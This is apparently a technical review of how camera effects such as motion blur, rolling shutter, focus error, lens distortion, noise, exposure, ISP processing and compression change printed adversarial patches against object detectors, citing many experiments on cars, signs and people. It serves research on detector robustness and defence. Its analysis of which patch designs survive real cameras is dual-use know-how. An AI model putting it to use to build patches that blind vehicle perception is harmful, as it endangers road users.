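Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of motion blur on a printed patch, to find out whether blur from fast movement would stop the attack. Driving real cars fast in a small area was too dangerous, so they fixed printed patches to the roofs of three palm-sized replicas with pull-back motors. They tested three detectors and had optimised the patch against the first, which had no defence and is called "undefended" below. The second had additional training on 780 images of a side street. The third, ARMOR, had also trained on images with blacked-out backgrounds and with random patches on the cars. The figures are the average confidence with which each detector found the cars, on a scale from 0 to 1.

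| Cars | Roof | Undefended | Additional training | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size, side street | bare | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Full-size, side street | printed patch | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Moving replicas | bare | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Moving replicas | printed patch | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The patch still worked on the moving replicas. It lowered the undefended detector's confidence by 0.81, compared with 0.82 on the full-size cars, and the second detector's by 0.72, compared with 0.58. The undefended detector's confidence on the patched replicas averaged 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.29, which suggests that it missed the cars in most frames and found them clearly in a few. ARMOR's confidence fell to 0.65 on the blurred replicas without the patch. Wang and colleagues suspect that the method makes the detector rely on features of the car itself, which look different when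 blurred.

The experiment does not measure how much blur an attack can withstand. The paper gives no vehicle speed, exposure time or blur length, and the team did not film the same replicas at rest. The differences between the two halves of the table therefore combine the effects of blur, scale, scene and the look of a toy car. The team also did not put a random pattern on the replicas' roofs, so some of the drop may come from covering the roof.

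Toy cars may blur even more than real ones, because blur relative to the size of the car depends on how many car lengths it travels during the exposure. A 7.5-centimetre replica is one sixtieth the length of a 4.5-metre car, so with the same exposure time, a replica at 0.25 metres per second blurs like a real car at 54 km/h. If the replicas ran at 1 metre per second, they blurred like a real car at 216 km/h. The test would then have been harsher than ordinary traffic, which would make the attack's survival more impressive.

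*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) tested printed roof patches on full-size cars filmed from above at 25 frames per second. It divided the average detection score with the patch by the average score without it, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack. For a grey car, the ratio was 0.343 in motion, 0.251 stationary in sunlight and 0.255 stationary in shade. For a white car, it was 0.286 in motion, 0.285 stationary in sunlight and 0.197 stationary in shade. The attack was about as strong or somewhat weaker when the cars moved.

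Blur probably didn't cause that small loss. A car at 30 km/h travels about 8 millimetres in one millisecond, and Woo and Lee give the roof patch's size as 1,189 by 841 millimetres, so a one-millisecond exposure would blur the patch by less than 1% of its length. Lighting also differed, as the moving cars were filmed in a mix of sun and shade and the still cars in one or the other. Woo and Lee print the same physical results and credit them to the 2021 paper, so the two publications report one experiment.

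Several teams add blur while they optimise a pattern, as one of the random changes in expectation over transformation (EOT). *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* uses blur to imitate camera shake and changes of resolution to imitate distance. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), an attack on traffic signs, simulates blur at various angles because bumps can shake the camera in any direction. On a real road at 20 to 30 km/h, the attacks from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* hid a speed-limit sign in 96% of frames and made the detector read 60 instead of 40 in 93%.

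Those results provide little evidence about blur, because the drive took place on a sunny day, when exposures are short. At 25 km/h the patch in the worked example would move at about 104 pixels per second, so an exposure of one millisecond would smear it by a tenth of a pixel. The same team also filmed at night, when exposures are longer, and there the hiding attack fell below 70% at some angles between 10 and 15 metres. They attribute the loss to light reflected from the sign, but that effect is hard to separate from blur in night-time footage.

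Slow driving, like bright light, produces little motion blur. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) used a phone inside a car moving at about 7 km/h to film a pedestrian with an A4 sheet on the chest. The detector found the person with confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank and missed the person when it carried the patch. The blank sheet is a good control for the effect of covering the body. But at 7 km/h, the image speed in the worked example is only 29 pixels per second, or about 0.6 pixels of smear in 20 milliseconds. The test therefore cannot show how the patch would perform at ordinary speeds after dark.

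Blur can also hide an object with no patch on it. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested adversarial patterns on the hulls of uncrewed boats and found that strong motion blur suppressed some detections of unpatched boats. The researchers therefore treat those results as measurements of the viewing condition, not the patch.

Motion changes the viewpoint as well as the sharpness of the image. *ALLUDE* (2026) rendered several camouflage textures on the same car model and scored the DETR detector by average precision, which is 0 when the detector finds nothing correctly and 1 when it makes no errors. One texture, RAUCA, reduced the score to 0.00 across changes of weather. When the camera moved along a path, the average score rose to 0.46, and no texture hid the car from every view. The new angles and distances could explain this rise without any blur, so measuring the effect of blur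 requires comparing still and moving cameras at the same viewpoints.

### Rolling shutter

With a rolling shutter, the bottom of an object that spans *h* rows and moves sideways at *u* pixels per second shifts relative to its top by

$$s = u\,h\,\frac{T}{R}$$

where *T* is the time the sensor takes to read all *R* rows. If a sensor reads 1,080 rows in 30 milliseconds, it needs about 1.4 milliseconds for the 50 rows of the patch. At 225 pixels per second, the bottom of the patch ends up 0.3 pixels further out than the top. A turn of 30 degrees per second adds or subtracts about 1.5 pixels, depending on its direction, which tilts the vertical edges by 1.7 degrees. The skew shrinks in proportion to the readout time, so a sensor that needs 10 milliseconds produces a third as much.

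In daylight, the skew of the approaching patch is about 14 times as long as its motion blur. Shortening the exposure further would not reduce the skew, because exposure time does not appear in the formula.

For a small patch the effect is nearly an affine transformation, which keeps straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. EOT usually optimises patterns under much larger distortions. The 2021 aerial study, for instance, rotated its patches at random by up to 20 degrees during optimisation. A skew of 0.3 or even 1.5 pixels is therefore unlikely to defeat a patch that works at different angles.

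Large objects skew by more pixels because they cover more rows. The camouflaged car crossing at 10 metres is about 300 pixels tall if it is 1.5 metres high, and the sensor takes 8.3 milliseconds to read those rows. At 3,000 pixels per second, the bottom of the car shifts 25 pixels relative to the top, a tilt of almost 5 degrees. Vibration can also bend the car's image. If the camera shakes 50 times a second, the sensor reads the car's 300 rows over about two fifths of a shake, so different parts of the bodywork shift by different amounts and straight panel edges become curved. The sensor reads the patch's 50 rows in only 7% of a shake, so the patch stays nearly straight.

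There is little direct evidence on how rolling shutter affects printed patterns. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an attack that uses rolling shutter. It lights a sign with rapidly changing light, and because the camera exposes different rows of the sign at different moments, the picture contains stripes that a person would not see. Drives at about 10, 20 and 30 km/h showed no clear link between speed and success, as the formula predicts, since the skew of the example patch is under 0.2 pixels at 30 km/h. But the pattern in this attack comes from the timing of the light, so its success does not show how well a printed texture would work.

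### Focus error

The disc over which a lens spreads an out-of-focus point is the blur circle. For a simple thin lens focused at distance *g*, its diameter in pixels is approximately

$$c \approx A f\left|\frac{1}{g} - \frac{1}{Z}\right|$$

where *A* is the diameter of the lens opening in metres and *f* is still the focal length in pixels. The approximation holds when *g* is much longer than the physical focal length. *Learning to Autofocus* (2020) uses the full thin-lens formula and warns that it greatly simplifies real lenses.

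If the example camera's pixels are 3 micrometres wide, its physical focal length is 6 millimetres and its aperture at f/2 is 3 millimetres across, so *Af* is 6. When the lens is focused at 6 metres, it spreads each point of the patch at 20 metres over a disc 0.7 pixels wide, and the 5-pixel stripes keep about 98% of their contrast.

The 6 metres comes from the hyperfocal distance. *Optimal Sample Lens Positioning in Digital Camera Systems* (2024) defines this as the closest focus distance that keeps objects at infinity acceptably sharp, and calculates it as the square of the physical focal length divided by the product of the aperture number and the diameter of the largest acceptable blur circle. If that diameter is one pixel, the example camera has a hyperfocal distance of 6 metres, and focusing there keeps everything from 3 metres to infinity within the limit. A camera with a short lens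 and small pixels can therefore capture a whole road scene without refocusing.

Production driving cameras generally have fixed focus. According to *Realistic Image Degradation with Measured PSF* (2018), the manufacturer of a driver-assistance camera sets the position of the lens relative to the sensor once, during production. *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes the cameras of driver-assistance systems, drones and self-driving cars as typically fixed-focus, because such lenses cope best with vibration. Autofocus errors, such as a lens that keeps moving back and forth or focuses on the wrong object, therefore mainly affect the phones and webcams that researchers use in experiments.

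A fixed-focus lens can still be out of focus. If an assembly error or heat moves the sensor 10 micrometres out of place, the f/2 lens blurs a point into a disc 5 micrometres (1.7 pixels) wide. The 5-pixel stripes would then keep about 86% of their contrast. Unlike an autofocus error, this blur would be much the same in every frame, so a laboratory could measure it once and reproduce it in a simulator.

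Many physical tests are filmed with phones. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* used a Huawei and a Samsung, the in-car pedestrian test used an iPhone 15 Pro, and *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) used an iPhone 16 Pro to take 540 frames of 30 kinds of patch at distances up to 9 metres. A phone behind a windscreen may focus on dirt or reflections on the glass instead of the patch. With the lens in the worked example, focusing at 2 metres would blur the distant patch with a circle 2.7 pixels wide and leave 68% of the contrast of the 5-pixel stripes. Focusing at 0.5 metres would widen the circle to about 12 pixels and leave less than 5% of the contrast. An attack that failed in such a frame might still work on a production camera. Locking the focus before filming prevents this error.

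Scale models, such as the 1:24 cars in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, create the opposite problem. A 1:24 model has to stand about 0.83 metres from the camera to look as large as a real car at 20 metres. A driving camera focused at 6 metres would blur it by about 6 pixels, so the experimenter has to refocus the lens or use a camera with autofocus. The photograph may then be sharp, but the lens is no longer focused as it would be on the road.

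Refocusing also changes the image geometry slightly. *The Influence of Autofocus Lenses in the Camera Calibration Process* (2024) shows that the effective focal length and image scale change with the focus distance. For a 6-millimetre lens, moving the focus from far away to 0.5 metres enlarges the image by about 1.2%. The 50-pixel patch grows by 0.6 pixels, and its centre moves 3.6 pixels outward. These changes would hardly affect the attack, but they would spoil a pixel-by-pixel comparison between a photograph and a render of the same scene.

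### Lens distortion and its correction

Real lenses move points towards or away from the centre of the image. For an ordinary lens, the usual model of this radial distortion is

$$r_d = r\,(1 + k_1 r^2 + k_2 r^4 + k_3 r^6)$$

*r* is the point's distance from the optical axis divided by its distance ahead of the camera, *r_d* is the value of *r* after distortion, and the *k* values describe the lens. Multiplying either ratio by the focal length in pixels converts it to pixels. The centre of the example patch has *r* = 3/20 = 0.15.

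A lens with *k*₁ = -0.3 and the other coefficients at zero pulls points inward and makes straight lines bulge (barrel distortion). It moves the patch 2 pixels towards the centre and shrinks its width by 2.0% and its height by 0.7%, to about 49.0 by 49.7 pixels. Apart from this change of position and proportions, the patch bends by only about 0.04 pixels. The distortion of a small patch is therefore almost exactly affine, and a pattern optimised with EOT for moderate changes of size and angle should tolerate it easily.

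The effect grows quickly towards the edge of the frame. When the car is 7 metres away, the patch is 143 pixels wide and centred 857 pixels from the middle of the image. The same lens moves it 47 pixels inward and squeezes its width by 17% and its height by 6%, but still bends it by only about one pixel. On a camouflaged car parked between 7 and 11.5 metres ahead, the lens compresses the near end horizontally by 17% and the far end by 6%. No single affine transformation describes this uneven compression, although changes of viewpoint alter the appearance of a curved car body far more.

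Many vision systems correct lens distortion before they run a detector, and the correction removes some detail. For each pixel of the corrected image, the software computes the matching position in the original, which usually falls between pixels, and blends the neighbouring pixels. With linear blending, a position halfway between two pixels averages them, which multiplies the contrast of stripes that repeat every *p* pixels by cos(π/*p*). Stripes that repeat every five pixels keep 81% of their contrast, and stripes that repeat every three pixels keep 50%. Contrast is unchanged where the position falls exactly on a pixel.

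The contrast lost to resampling varies across the patch. In the example, the correction stretches the patch by 2%, so the sampling position drifts by about one pixel from one side to the other. Some of the 5-pixel stripes lose 19% of their contrast while others lose none. In daylight, this resampling removes much more detail than the 0.02 pixels of motion blur. A simulator with a pinhole camera has no distortion to correct, so its frames also lack the resampling.

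D’Urso and colleagues included lens distortion in their detector's training images. They calibrated the camera of their small research vehicle, removed the distortion from photographs of the background, pasted in traffic signs and then distorted the combined images with the calibrated model, so the signs had the geometry that the camera would give them. Their patches did not need to work during motion, because the vehicle and the stop sign stood still for 15 seconds in each trial. They also ran no version of the experiment without the distortion step, so their results cannot show how much that step changed the measured effect of the patches.

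## How do noise, automatic exposure, processing and compression change it?

Noise, exposure, colour processing and compression depend less on geometry than blur and skew do, and more on light levels and proprietary software. A researcher can calculate some of their effects on a pattern but has to measure the rest.

### Noise by day and by night

A pixel converts incoming photons into electrons, and the sensor measures their number. This count includes the photon noise described earlier, also called shot noise. The electronics add another random error, called read noise, when they read the count, and this error is equally large in bright and dark parts of the image. *ISPCloak* (2026), which concerns disguising AI-generated pictures as photographs, uses the standard model, in which shot noise follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals the average count, and read noise follows a Gaussian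 distribution.

If a pixel collects *S* electrons on average and the read noise has a standard deviation of σ electrons, the two variances add up:

$$\text{variance} = S + \sigma^2, \qquad \text{SNR} = \frac{S}{\sqrt{S+\sigma^2}}$$

A pixel that collects 1,800 electrons with a read noise of 3 electrons has a variance of 1,809 and a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of about 42, so its value varies by about 2.4% from frame to frame. With one sixteenth of the light, it collects 112.5 electrons, the variance is 121.5 and the SNR drops to about 10.

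A pattern can affect a detector only if its neighbouring parts remain distinguishable. For two pixels that collect *S*₁ and *S*₂ electrons, the size of the difference relative to its noise is

$$d = \frac{S_1 - S_2}{\sqrt{S_1 + S_2 + 2\sigma^2}}$$

Suppose white paper gives 1,800 electrons per pixel and black ink one twentieth of that.

| Neighbouring parts of the patch | *d* in full light | *d* in one sixteenth of the light |
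|---|---|---|
| White and black | 39 | 9 |
| White and a grey 10% darker | 3.1 | 0.7 |

By day, single pixels show the black-and-white structure clearly and the faint grey step fairly well. At night, the black and white parts still stand out, but noise hides the grey step in single pixels. Averaging over *n* pixels multiplies *d* by √*n*, so cells of 4 by 4 pixels at night are as distinct as single pixels in full light. Noise, like blur, therefore mostly removes fine detail, starting with low-contrast detail. If the light on the patch stays the same, the grey step is as clear at night from 5 metres as in full light from 20 metres.

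A camera reaches this noisy state only in quite dark scenes, because it lengthens the exposure first. Until the exposure time reaches its limit, each pixel collects roughly the same number of electrons, and the pattern is blurred by motion instead of gaining noise.

Few tests of printed patterns reach such low light. *TPatch*, whose patch works only when the attacker triggers it, succeeded nearly 100% of the time at 2,000, 400 and 100 lux. But 100 lux is far brighter than an unlit road at night, so the experiment provides little evidence about noise there.

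### Metering and clipping

Automatic exposure is a feedback loop that adjusts the exposure time or gain to keep the image near a target brightness. According to Kühr and colleagues, software after the ISP often sends these adjustments back to the sensor, although some sensors calculate them on the chip.

A small patch has almost no effect on automatic exposure. Suppose the camera keeps the frame's average at 18% of the largest value a pixel can record. If the light is even and the scene reflects 18% of it on average, a patch of white paper that reflects 80% is recorded at 80% of the maximum. If the rest of the scene is in shade and the patch is in sunlight five times as strong, the patch should reach 400% of the maximum, but its pixels are clipped at 100%.

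Every shade on the patch that reflects more than 20% of the light now has the same value, so the detail in its lighter half disappears. Clipping also changes colours, because it acts on red, green and blue separately. Without clipping, the camera would record an orange ink that reflects 80% of red light, 40% of green and 10% of blue at 400%, 200% and 50%. With clipping, it records 100%, 100% and 50%, which is a pale yellow.

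A patch in front of a bright sky is underexposed instead. If automatic exposure cuts the exposure to a fifth, the white paper gives 360 electrons instead of 1,800, with an SNR of about 19. The patch looks dark and somewhat noisier, but its shades remain distinct. Overexposure therefore damages a pattern far more than underexposure by the same factor, because no later processing can restore the clipped values.

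Exposure control also takes time to adapt. Suppose a car leaves a tunnel and the scene becomes 64 times as bright, which is six doublings. If the control closes 20% of the remaining gap (measured in doublings) with each frame, the picture is still about twice as bright as intended after eight frames. At 20 frames per second and 54 km/h, the car travels 6 metres in that time. A patch just outside the tunnel might fail in those frames and work in later ones, so its success rate would depend on which frame the experimenter starts counting from.

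### Schack's lamp experiment

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh ran the most detailed published test of clipping, in *Breaking the Illusion* (2024). They arranged a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person in a room and printed an adversarial patch on ordinary paper. The patch came from earlier research and was meant to suppress every detection in the image without touching the objects. By default it was a quarter as wide as the image. They used a 720p Microsoft webcam and repeated the brightness and hue experiments with a 1080p Ausdom webcam.

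The experiments measured the YOLOv3 detector's mean average precision (mAP), which is its average precision averaged over the object classes. A successful patch lowers the mAP. Each experiment also had digital versions, made by inserting the patch into an image and transforming the result.

The brightness test used a lamp adjusted so that a light sensor in the room read between 4 and 61 lux. The exposure time was fixed, because automatic exposure would have compensated for the lamp, and was chosen to give a natural-looking picture in moderate light. As the light grew stronger, the image began to clip and the printed patch stopped working, so that the mAP matched that of the same scene without a patch. Dimming the lamp hardly reduced the patch's effect, although the camera's sensor collected fewer photons. The digital patch worked equally well over the whole range.

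The hue test varied the colour of the lamp. For the digital comparison, a small neural network was trained to reproduce the photographed scene as closely as possible through digital colour changes. In the highlighted example, the detector's mAP was 0.40 in the photograph with the printed patch and 0.14 in the digital counterpart, so the physical patch was much weaker than its closest digital imitation. Across the full range of lamp colours, the physical patch failed at hues between 200 and 300 degrees, roughly from blue to magenta. The digital patch showed only slight disturbances, between 150 and 200 degrees. Without a patch, the detector performed consistently under every lamp colour.

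The hue result includes the effects of the lamp, ink, paper and camera. At each wavelength, a surface reflects the lamp's light multiplied by its reflectance. If a red ink reflects 80% of red light and 5% of blue, and a black ink reflects 5% of both, even a perfect camera would record them as identical under a purely blue lamp. A digital hue shift changes the red to another strong colour but leaves the black unchanged, so the two remain distinct. The printed patch could therefore lose its structure before any light reaches the lens.

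The camera may have added to the loss. A blue lamp can clip the blue channel while the red channel stays almost empty, and the paper notes that changing the lamp's hue also changed its brightness. It also suggests another possible cause, that the images used to train the patch contain few red and violet scenes. The experiment cannot separate these causes. *TRAP* (2026), an attack on models that control robots, corrects for printer, lighting and camera together. It uses a small network trained on the difference between a colour board's digital colours and the colours in photographs of the printed board under real conditions.

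The brightness result is easier to attribute to the camera, because a brighter lamp of the same colour does not change the relations between the inks. Those relations disappeared when the pixels reached their maximum value. But the experiment was designed to produce this clipping, so the result does not show how often a camera with working exposure control would clip a patch on the road.

### A patch under automatic exposure

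*Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) tested a printed patch with automatic exposure switched on. The patch imitates dirt on the road and makes a lane-centring system steer out of its lane. In a 1:12 model of a road, the researchers pointed the official camera device of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, at the patch under 12 combinations of studio, room and window light. The light ranged from 15 to 1,210 lux. Without the patch, the system's desired steering angle was 0.9 degrees to the right.

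| Light on the model road | Desired steering with the patch |
|---|---|
| 252 to 1,210 lux (ten conditions) | 23.9 to 24.5 degrees left |
| 160 lux | 20.7 degrees left |
| 15 lux | 20.2 degrees left |

The attack worked in all 12 conditions but lost about a sixth of its effect in the two darkest. The camera images looked much alike in the other ten. The researchers think automatic exposure kept the attack working by holding the brightness of the network's input nearly constant.

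The result is compatible with Schack's, since one camera could adapt to the lamp and the other could not. But the comparison is loose because the target models, the tasks and the size of the patches in the image all differ. The brightest light on the model road was similar to midday under heavy cloud, and direct sunlight is about a hundred times stronger. The road also had nothing like a sunlit sign in front of a dark tree, where exposure control cannot suit both.

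### Sensors that combine exposures

Production driving cameras can avoid much of this clipping. According to Kühr and colleagues, carmakers often use high-dynamic-range (HDR) sensors. Some have several light-sensitive elements in each pixel, and others merge images taken with different settings.

Suppose a sensor takes a long exposure and another one-sixteenth as long. In the example above without a tunnel, the white paper reached 400% of the pixel's maximum. The short exposure records it at 25%, so it preserves the lighter half of the pattern, but with more noise. If a pixel clips at 10,000 electrons, its SNR just below that limit is about 100. Slightly brighter parts of the patch have to come from the short exposure, which collects about 625 electrons there and has an SNR of about 25. That is still more than enough for a printed pattern.

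Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lights, Camera, Attack* that when a sensor takes its exposures one after another, merging them assumes that the scene and lighting stay the same during the sequence. They list the known failures when either changes, including inconsistent images of flickering LEDs and ghosting when something moves. The patch at 20 metres in the earlier worked example moves at 225 pixels per second, so it shifts by 2.25 pixels between two exposures taken 10 milliseconds apart. Averaging two copies of a striped pattern that lie *d* pixels apart multiplies the contrast of stripes with period *p* by |cos(π*d*/*p*)|. With this shift, stripes that repeat every 5 pixels would keep 16% of their contrast, and stripes that repeat every 10 pixels would keep 76%.

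Real pipelines try to align the exposures first and draw most parts of the image mainly from one exposure, so the usual loss should be smaller. Sensors that capture the whole brightness range at once have no time gap between exposures. The webcams in the lamp experiment used a fixed exposure, so they probably show more clipping than a modern driving camera would and no merging errors.

### From colour mosaic to finished picture

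The ISP first makes a large change to a pattern during demosaicing, when it fills in the missing colours at each pixel. On a Bayer sensor, red pixels are two apart in each direction, as are blue ones, so the sensor cannot properly record red or blue stripes that repeat more often than every four pixels.

A perfectly sharp lens could project black and white vertical stripes, each exactly one pixel wide, onto the sensor. If the white stripes fall on the columns that contain the red filters, every red pixel records white, every blue pixel records black, and the green pixels are split evenly between the two. Simple interpolation turns the pattern into orange with a fine green ripple. If the patch shifts sideways by one pixel, the orange becomes blue. Lens blur weakens the effect in practice, but a distant patch with sharp fine texture can still produce colours that are not in the printed pattern.

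Some driving cameras do not use the Bayer pattern. Kühr and colleagues describe automotive variants with "clear" pixels, which respond to all colours. One of them, RCCC, has one red and three clear pixels in each block of four, so it cannot tell a green area from a blue one if both reflect the same total amount of light. An adversarial pattern that depends on that distinction would lose it, and a simulator that outputs full red, green and blue values at each pixel would not show the loss.

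Denoising averages neighbouring pixels that have similar values. The bilateral filter, a common form, gives less weight to neighbours that are further away or differ more in brightness. If the filter's tolerance is 10 brightness levels, a neighbour that differs by 10 levels keeps 61% of its weight, and one that differs by 50 keeps practically none. Denoising therefore preserves strong edges in a patch but smooths away faint texture along with the noise. Many ISPs denoise more strongly in low light, when noise already makes faint detail less reliable.

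Sharpening instead increases the contrast of fine detail, and it also amplifies noise. A typical method subtracts a blurred copy of the image from the original and adds the difference back. If the blur averages three pixels and the ISP adds the full difference, the contrast of 5-pixel stripes grows by 46%. In the earlier example, a motion blur of 10 milliseconds left 70% of those stripes' contrast, which this sharpening would raise to about 102%. A blur of 20 milliseconds left only 11%, which sharpening would raise to 16%.

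White balance multiplies each colour channel by one factor across the whole frame to remove the tint of the light. This preserves the ratios between pixel values in each channel of a small patch, unless a channel clips. Camouflage can change the factors. One simple method chooses them by assuming that the scene is grey on average. If a reddish camouflaged car covers 40% of the frame and reflects twice as much red as its grey surroundings, this method cuts red by 29% everywhere, including on the car. A patch of the same colour that covers 1% of the frame reduces red by only 1%.

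Tone mapping then sets how far apart two shades are in the image. On the sRGB curve, surfaces at 5% and 15% of full light are 45 levels apart, while surfaces at 80% and 90% are only 12 levels apart, though both pairs differ by 10% of full light. Exposure and tone mapping interact because a brighter exposure moves the patch's light shades to the flatter part of the curve.

Two studies suggest that an overall colour shift harms a patch less than a loss of texture does. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) compared a patch with two copies, one recoloured with its texture intact and one with its texture blurred. The recoloured copy had almost the same success rate as the original, and the blurred one did much worse. Schack and colleagues reduced the number of colours in digital images to between 2 and 600, whereas a natural picture of such a scene has more than 50,000. Patches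 that imitated the printed version performed almost exactly like the original digital patch. When they removed fine detail instead, the patch had no effect below a certain level of detail. These results are consistent with the failure under the blue lamp, because a coloured lamp can make different inks look the same, whereas recolouring keeps them distinct.

### The same scene through different processors

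*Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* best isolated the effect of the image signal processor. The researchers used one camera to photograph 1,000 images on a monitor, then sent the same raw data through four processing chains. Two were commercial hardware processors, the ARM Mali C71 and the Movidius Myriad 2. The other two were simple software versions, one with only demosaicing and one that added a bilateral filter. The researchers adapted a copy of the same image classifier to each chain's output, so that unfamiliar colours would not explain a failure.

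A faint perturbation, optimised for one processing chain and added to the raw data, produced the intended wrong label in 93.5% to 98.2% of images on that chain. Most perturbations transferred poorly, causing an error on another chain in only 14.5% to 40.4% of cases. The exception was perturbations designed for the chain with the bilateral denoising filter. These had to survive the filter's smoothing, and they also fooled the chain without the filter in 94.3% of cases. Perturbations designed without the filter fooled the filtered chain in only 40.4%.

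These perturbations were nearly invisible and covered the whole image, so a printed patch with strong contrast should be less sensitive. Wei, Wang and colleagues tested actual patches in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (2024). They photographed a person carrying a patch next to a person without one, using two dedicated cameras and four phones. Each device took 20 pictures of each patch over four sessions. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the YOLOv5 detector missed the person with the patch.

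| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AdvPatch (2019) | 20 | 35 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| T-SEA (2023) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CAP without a simulated ISP | 55 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 75 |
| CAP with random ISP settings | 75 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 50 |
| CAP, full method | 95 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 |

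AdvPatch, an older patch for hiding people, worked in 7 of 20 pictures from the Canon and in none from the iPhone. The detector's confidence in the person without a patch stayed fairly stable across cameras, so the differences came from how each camera rendered the pattern. The ISP is not the only cause, because the six devices also have different lenses, sensors and resolutions. None of them is an automotive camera. With 20 pictures per cell, gaps of 10 or 15 percentage points may be chance.

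CAP, the team's own method, trains a neural network to imitate an ISP with adjustable colour, tone and denoising settings. The optimiser then alternates between improving the patch and searching for the settings that weaken it most. This raised the average success rate from 70.0% to 95.8%, whereas random settings gave no improvement (68.3%). Adding random processing to EOT may therefore help an attacker little, much as Hingun and colleagues found for random noise and colour shifts.

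In a separate digital test, Wei and colleagues inserted patches into 288 photographs containing 855 people and applied four ISP settings. Attack success rates mostly rose, although they write that ISP processing inherently weakens attacks. AdvPatch succeeded against 19.7% of people in the original images and between 22.9% and 38.3% after processing. Only one of the 32 combinations of eight adversarial patches and four settings had a lower success rate than the same patch in the original images.

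Part of the rise is unrelated to adversarial patterns, because processing also raised the rate for a patch of random noise, from 7.3% to between 8.5% and 14.9%. With the random patch's rate subtracted, AdvPatch's rate still rose, from 12.4 percentage points in the original images to between 14.4 and 23.4 after processing. The photographs had already passed through a camera's ISP, so the experiment tested a second round of processing, and the first may have removed the detail most at risk.

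### What compression removes

JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from uniform brightness to very fine checks. It divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are larger for fine patterns, so weak ones are rounded to zero.

The finest vertical stripes that JPEG encodes alternate at almost every pixel. If their brightness varies by up to *A* levels either side of the average, the wave has a strength of about 5.66*A*. At quality 50, JPEG's standard step for this wave is 61, so the strength is rounded to the nearest multiple of 61, and stripes that vary by less than about 5.4 levels disappear. Stripes that vary by 60 levels have a strength of 339, which rounds to 366, so they come back varying by about 65 levels.

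This explains why results on invisible perturbations do not carry over to patches. Researchers typically limit such perturbations to a few brightness levels, which compression can erase. Printed patches often vary by tens of levels, so the distortion usually changes the strength of their detail only slightly. A patch that has already lost contrast to distance and blur is more vulnerable.

Video codecs such as H.264 and H.265 use the same idea and also predict each frame from earlier ones. Their quantisation parameter (QP) runs from 0 to 51, and the rounding step doubles with every increase of 6. The step is about 6 levels at QP 20 and about 20 levels at QP 30.

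Most codecs also store colour more coarsely than brightness. In the usual 4:2:0 format, four neighbouring pixels have separate brightness values but share one pair of colour values. Equally bright red and green stripes one pixel wide therefore merge into a single muddy colour. This removes relatively little red and blue detail beyond what is lost at the Bayer filter, which already samples those colours only at every second pixel.

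### Which frames does the detector receive?

Compression matters for an attack on a vehicle only if the detector works on compressed frames, and in most cases it probably does not. *Impact of Video Compression Artifacts on Fisheye Camera Visual Perception Tasks* (Sakthi, Kerofsky and colleagues, 2024), a study mainly from the chip maker Qualcomm, explains that developers compress the data they store for training, while the trained model generally runs on uncompressed data. It puts the storage needs of automated driving in the order of exabytes (billions of gigabytes), so lossless formats are not enough.

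*AdaptAV* (2026) similarly reports that camera sensors in automated vehicles, unlike webcams, have no built-in codec and deliver raw frames. Its system compresses the frames with H.264 only for upload to a larger model in the cloud, because a single full-HD camera at 30 frames per second would otherwise need about 1.4 gigabits per second. Compression reduced the video from 286 gigabytes to 4.2.

The openpilot software follows the same division. According to ai-hpc's *camerad*, an independent guide to its camera code, the driving model receives frames from the ISP through shared memory. The software encodes its camera streams separately for recording. The frames are in YUV, a format that separates brightness from colour and often stores colour at lower resolution, so a detector can receive images with colour subsampling but no block quantisation.

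These descriptions cover individual systems and may not represent cars on the road in general. Kühr and colleagues note that an ISP can often compress its output, and a model that runs outside the vehicle will usually receive compressed video. For onboard perception, though, compression mainly affects recorded datasets and footage from the phones and webcams used in many patch experiments. Adding heavy JPEG artefacts to a simulator's frames could therefore make them less like what a car's detector receives.

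Compression can still affect a detector indirectly if it was trained on uncompressed images. Sakthi and colleagues tested such a detector, YOLOv7, on fisheye images compressed at different settings. Below QP 20, the three encoding methods gave nearly the same accuracy. At QP 30, mAP fell by about 1% with two of them and by more than 2% with the third, H.265 with prediction between frames. The images showed ordinary vehicles, people and signs, without patches. A patch test on a compressed recording should therefore use a QP below this level, or the patch's measured success rate will include detection failures caused by compression.

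### Measured effects on patches

Few measurements on patches have been published, and most concern JPEG. *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (2022) saved the patches as JPEG files and reloaded them before the attack. In four comparisons, the success rate of its own patch fell by 2.5 to 9.5 percentage points and that of an earlier patch by 4.0 to 11.8, so most of the effect survived. But a camera compresses the whole frame, in which the patch is smaller. Compressing the patch file damages it at full resolution, and shrinking it into the scene then averages away part of the damage.

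Wei and colleagues tested compressing the whole image as a possible defence. In their digital test, compression lowered average precision for people carrying the full CAP patch from 37.7% to 36.8%, and for people without a patch from 85.0% to 84.7%. In the photographs, JPEG lowered the full patch's success rate slightly, from 95.8% to 93.3%, but raised the success rates of the two weaker versions of CAP from 70.0% to 90.8% and from 68.3% to 89.2%.

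Compression helped the weaker attacks in the photographs, possibly because it lowered the detector's confidence in people it had barely detected. In the digital test, there was no sign that JPEG harmed the detection of people without patches, but that test used different images. It is unclear whether compression strengthened the pattern's effect or weakened the detector, because there is no success rate for compressed photographs of a random patch.

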